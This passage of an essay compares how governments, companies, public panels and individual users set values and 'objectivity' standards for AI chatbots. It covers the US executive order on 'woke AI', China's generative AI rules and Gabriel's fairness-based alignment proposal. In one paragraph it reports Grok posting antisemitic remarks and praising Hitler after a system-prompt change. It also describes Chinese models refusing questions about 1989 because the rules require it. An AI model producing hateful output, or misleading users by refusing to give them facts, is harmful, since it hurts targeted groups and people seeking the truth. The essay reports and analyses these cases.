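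The Defense Department had already made objectivity a condition of purchase. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a January 2026 speech, defined responsible AI partly as "objectively truthful AI capabilities". The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes the memo in which he ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion". The same passage requires models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. That requirement is separate from objectivity, because a company can refuse to help select bombing targets without saying anything false.

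The R Street item also asks what objectivity would mean in judging an adversary's intentions. Analysts can check a report of troop movements against photographs, but an inference about a general's plans depends on prior assumptions, and a decision to act on that inference depends on the consequences of being wrong. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, likewise criticises the strategy for giving so much weight to an undefined criterion.

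No agency appears to have publicly suspended or ended a contract under the order by mid-November 2026. The Pentagon removed Anthropic from its supply chain in a separate dispute, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the removal under a law on supply-chain security. The ruling could make contractors more cautious about airing disputes with the department, in which case outsiders would also learn less about how officials apply the principles.

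### The arguments for and against the order

The government's main reason is accuracy. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) argues that ideological bias distorts answers and erodes public trust. The order it describes adds that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI but must not buy models that sacrifice truth to ideology. This is a reasonable position for a buyer, because an agency has to specify what it wants and a citizen asking about benefits usually can't turn to a competing agency.

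The texts also support the claim that the order is restrained. It covers only government purchases, lets vendors disclose their ideological judgments, and directs agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. It may still affect other users, because a developer may find it cheaper to change one model for everybody than to maintain a separate one for the government.

One objection is that the order takes a side while calling itself neutral. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's brief on the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), quotes the chair of Congress's DEI caucus describing the principles behind DEI as "rooted in the unfinished promises of our Constitution". Someone who believes this will see a ban on DEI as a political programme. Defenders can answer that "ideological dogmas" covers the right as well as the left, and that DEI was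 just the example with well-known failures. That answer fits the order's general wording but not its list of forbidden concepts. The objection applies to the order and the March draft, but is much weaker against the texts that name no ideology.

Critics also consider the requirement too vague to enforce. In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomes the removal of the principles, which she considers unworkable "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, supports testing for bias but fears that officials could apply the label "ideological content" to whatever they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks an official could still use the final clause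 to pressure a vendor, though with less opportunity than before. GSA says it made the changes to clarify definitions and reduce burdens. Its retreat fits the critics' account, though it has not conceded that the idea was unworkable.

A court case about a different order, issued in March 2026, suggests how much a definition can matter. That order bars contractors from "racially discriminatory DEI activities". According to Arnold & Porter's *DEI-Fined* (2026), a federal judge in Maryland found the phrase "far from self-explanatory" and thought it might well have violated the right to free speech if left undefined. He declined to block the order because it defined the activities as disparate treatment, an established legal term for intentional discrimination. "Ideological dogma" has no such settled meaning. The judge's reasoning may not apply to it, however, because describing a product the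 government wants to buy is different from regulating how contractors treat people.

The order's authority comes from an elected president and from the government's position as a customer. The people who will use the chatbots have no direct say, and a later president could name a different ideology. Vendors can answer a notice or contest a termination as they would in any contract dispute, and federal staff can report bad answers. But the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a citizen who receives slanted advice can't sue under it.

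### China's core socialist values

China does not claim that its rules for generative AI are neutral. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, harmony, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. The measures forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or undermines national unity, and they also require steps against discrimination.

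A draft from April 2023 required generated content to be true and accurate. After public comment, the regulators asked instead for effective measures to make it more accurate. GSA similarly replaced a duty to ensure truthfulness with a duty to make a reasonable effort, probably because no developer can guarantee that a language model will always be right.

China's standards body made the political requirement more exact in 2024. Providers must test that a model refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model cannot pass by avoiding those subjects. A Chinese provider may therefore have a clearer idea of what the state expects than an American vendor working from the phrase "unsolicited ideological content". But a precise rule can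 still require a model to mislead. A student who asks about the suppression of the 1989 protests may get a refusal because of the rule, not because the facts are uncertain.

The authority here belongs to the state and the Communist Party, which claims to represent the whole people. The rules leave out citizens who reject the party's account of their interests. Users can complain to the provider or the authorities that an answer breaks the rules, but they cannot challenge the values themselves in an election or an independent court. Americans who object to the executive order, by contrast, can campaign against it and vote for someone who promises to repeal it.

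### Rules that companies write

Most users outside government depend on rules that a company has written. The 2025 text of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, tells them to "assume an objective point of view" by default, but does not ask for balance about fundamental violations of human rights. Anthropic's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, asks that Claude be seen as "fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum" and warns against false balance. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, promised in 2023 to build "a maximum truth-seeking AI".

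These aims can conflict. A true statement about an election may make people on one side trust a model less, so an answer that everyone trusts may have to leave it out. OpenAI's exception for human rights rests on a moral judgment, as does any decision about which disputes call for balance. Seeking truth alone gives a model no guidance about what to do once it has the facts, although that aim appears to avoid moral judgments.

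Publishing a chatbot's instructions matters because it gives critics something specific to question. xAI began publishing the standing instructions for its chatbot Grok in May 2025. In July it added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. Critics could find the instruction, and xAI removed it. The company later blamed other, outdated instructions that had become active by mistake. Publishing the instructions did not prevent the failure and may not have revealed its cause.

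A company's authority comes from owning the product and from users agreeing to its terms. That agreement means little for an employee whose employer chose the chatbot, and nothing for a woman whose son follows its advice about her. Users can complain or switch to a competitor, and journalists can compare a model's conduct with its published rules, but none of them can force a correction. Companies can meet Longino's condition that fruitful criticism needs venues by publishing their rules, but they still decide whether criticism changes anything.

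### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a model's principles. Participants voted on one another's proposals and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, kept those with broad support, and turned them into principles that Anthropic could use in training.

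They did not simply count votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, then favoured statements that did well in both. Roughly, it multiplied the share of each group that agreed. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other 300:

| | Agree in the larger group | Agree in the smaller group | Agree overall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 95% | 30% | 75.5% | 0.29 |
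| Statement 2 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |

A simple vote would put statement 1 narrowly ahead, while the product puts statement 2 far ahead. Using the product protects the smaller group from principles most of its members reject, but it also leaves out the questions that divide the groups most, such as whether a model should put individual liberty above the common good. A developer still has to decide how the model should handle them.

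About half of the public's principles matched Anthropic's own. When asked about values, many people chose objectivity and impartiality, which the public's version emphasized more than Anthropic's did. Anthropic trained one model on each set of principles. The two models performed equally well on language and mathematics and had similar political leanings, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test. This is encouraging evidence that public involvement doesn't have to make a model less capable, although it comes from one experiment with a small model.

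OpenAI took a more limited approach in 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare answers to contested questions. It then changed some parts of its *Model Spec* where their judgments differed from its own.

Such exercises gain authority from including people with no stake in the company. But participants are not elected, a thousand Americans can't speak for users in Lagos or Jakarta, and the organisers choose the questions and edit the results. A later panel could correct an earlier one, but participants can't hold a company to what they decided.

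### Letting each user choose

A company could leave much of this decision to each user. ChatGPT and several rivals already let people save instructions or pick a style, such as blunt or friendly. Users have a clear claim to choose these settings, because adults are entitled to decide what sort of advice they want about their own lives. Even the American order permits ideological judgments that a user has asked for.

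The man with the care-home question could tell his chatbot to rank safety first, and his sister could tell hers to rank their mother's wishes first. Each would get advice that followed the chosen setting, but they would be no closer to agreement, and their mother, who has the most at stake, would have chosen neither setting. Letting users choose works best when the consequences fall mainly on the person who chooses. It cannot settle how a hospital should divide its beds among patients with different priorities.

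A setting is the easiest of these rules to correct, since users can change it in a minute. But they must first notice that something is wrong, and a user who has asked never to hear objections may not. No setting can undo the developers' choice of texts and raters, so a company that offers settings still decides which options users have.

### Principles for people who disagree

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, proposed a different standard in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that designers should not try to find the one true morality and build it into machines. They should look for principles that people can accept as fair despite their moral disagreements. His argument runs roughly as follows:

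1. Designers cannot avoid values, since the way they build a system affects which values it can follow.
2. Obeying a user's instructions or preferences is not enough, because these can be mistaken or harm other people.
3. People with different moral and religious beliefs will have to live with the same systems.
4. Even someone who had found the true morality could not convince everyone of it, and imposing it on the rest would deny them a say in rules that govern them.
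5. So the aim should be principles that people can endorse without giving up their different beliefs.

Gabriel considers three ways to find principles for AI. Designers could look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles, such as human rights, that people support for different reasons. They could use Rawls's veil of ignorance and ask what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Or they could combine people's actual views through voting or another democratic procedure.

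The veil of ignorance helps somewhat with the care home. Someone who did not know whether she would be the mother, the son or the sister would hardly accept a rule that gave the mother's distress no weight. She would also want correct figures about falls, whoever she turned out to be. But she might not know exactly how to weigh safety against distress.

The most serious objection is that fairness is itself a disputed value. Suppose a woman believes that God requires children to care for their parents at home. She may see no reason to prefer a weaker principle just because unbelievers can accept it too. If Gabriel replies that principles need to be acceptable only to reasonable people, he has to say who is reasonable, and that could exclude her before the discussion begins. The three methods can also disagree. A consensus on human rights may not cover her duty, while her town might vote to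 affirm it. Choosing between the methods requires another principle, which people can also dispute.

Gabriel can concede that his proposal rests on values, since he never claimed otherwise. He only needs to claim that people who must share a system should prefer terms that others can also accept. The believer has a practical reason to agree, because without such terms a government hostile to her religion could one day write the rules. Supporters of the executive order can likewise ask, without changing their minds about DEI, whether they would accept a test for "unsolicited ideological content" if their opponents decided what it covered. Many people on both sides would probably want a definition, a published method and an independent appeal. Self-interest is a weaker reason for a group that expects to stay in power, so its members would have to care about fairness to the people they outvote.
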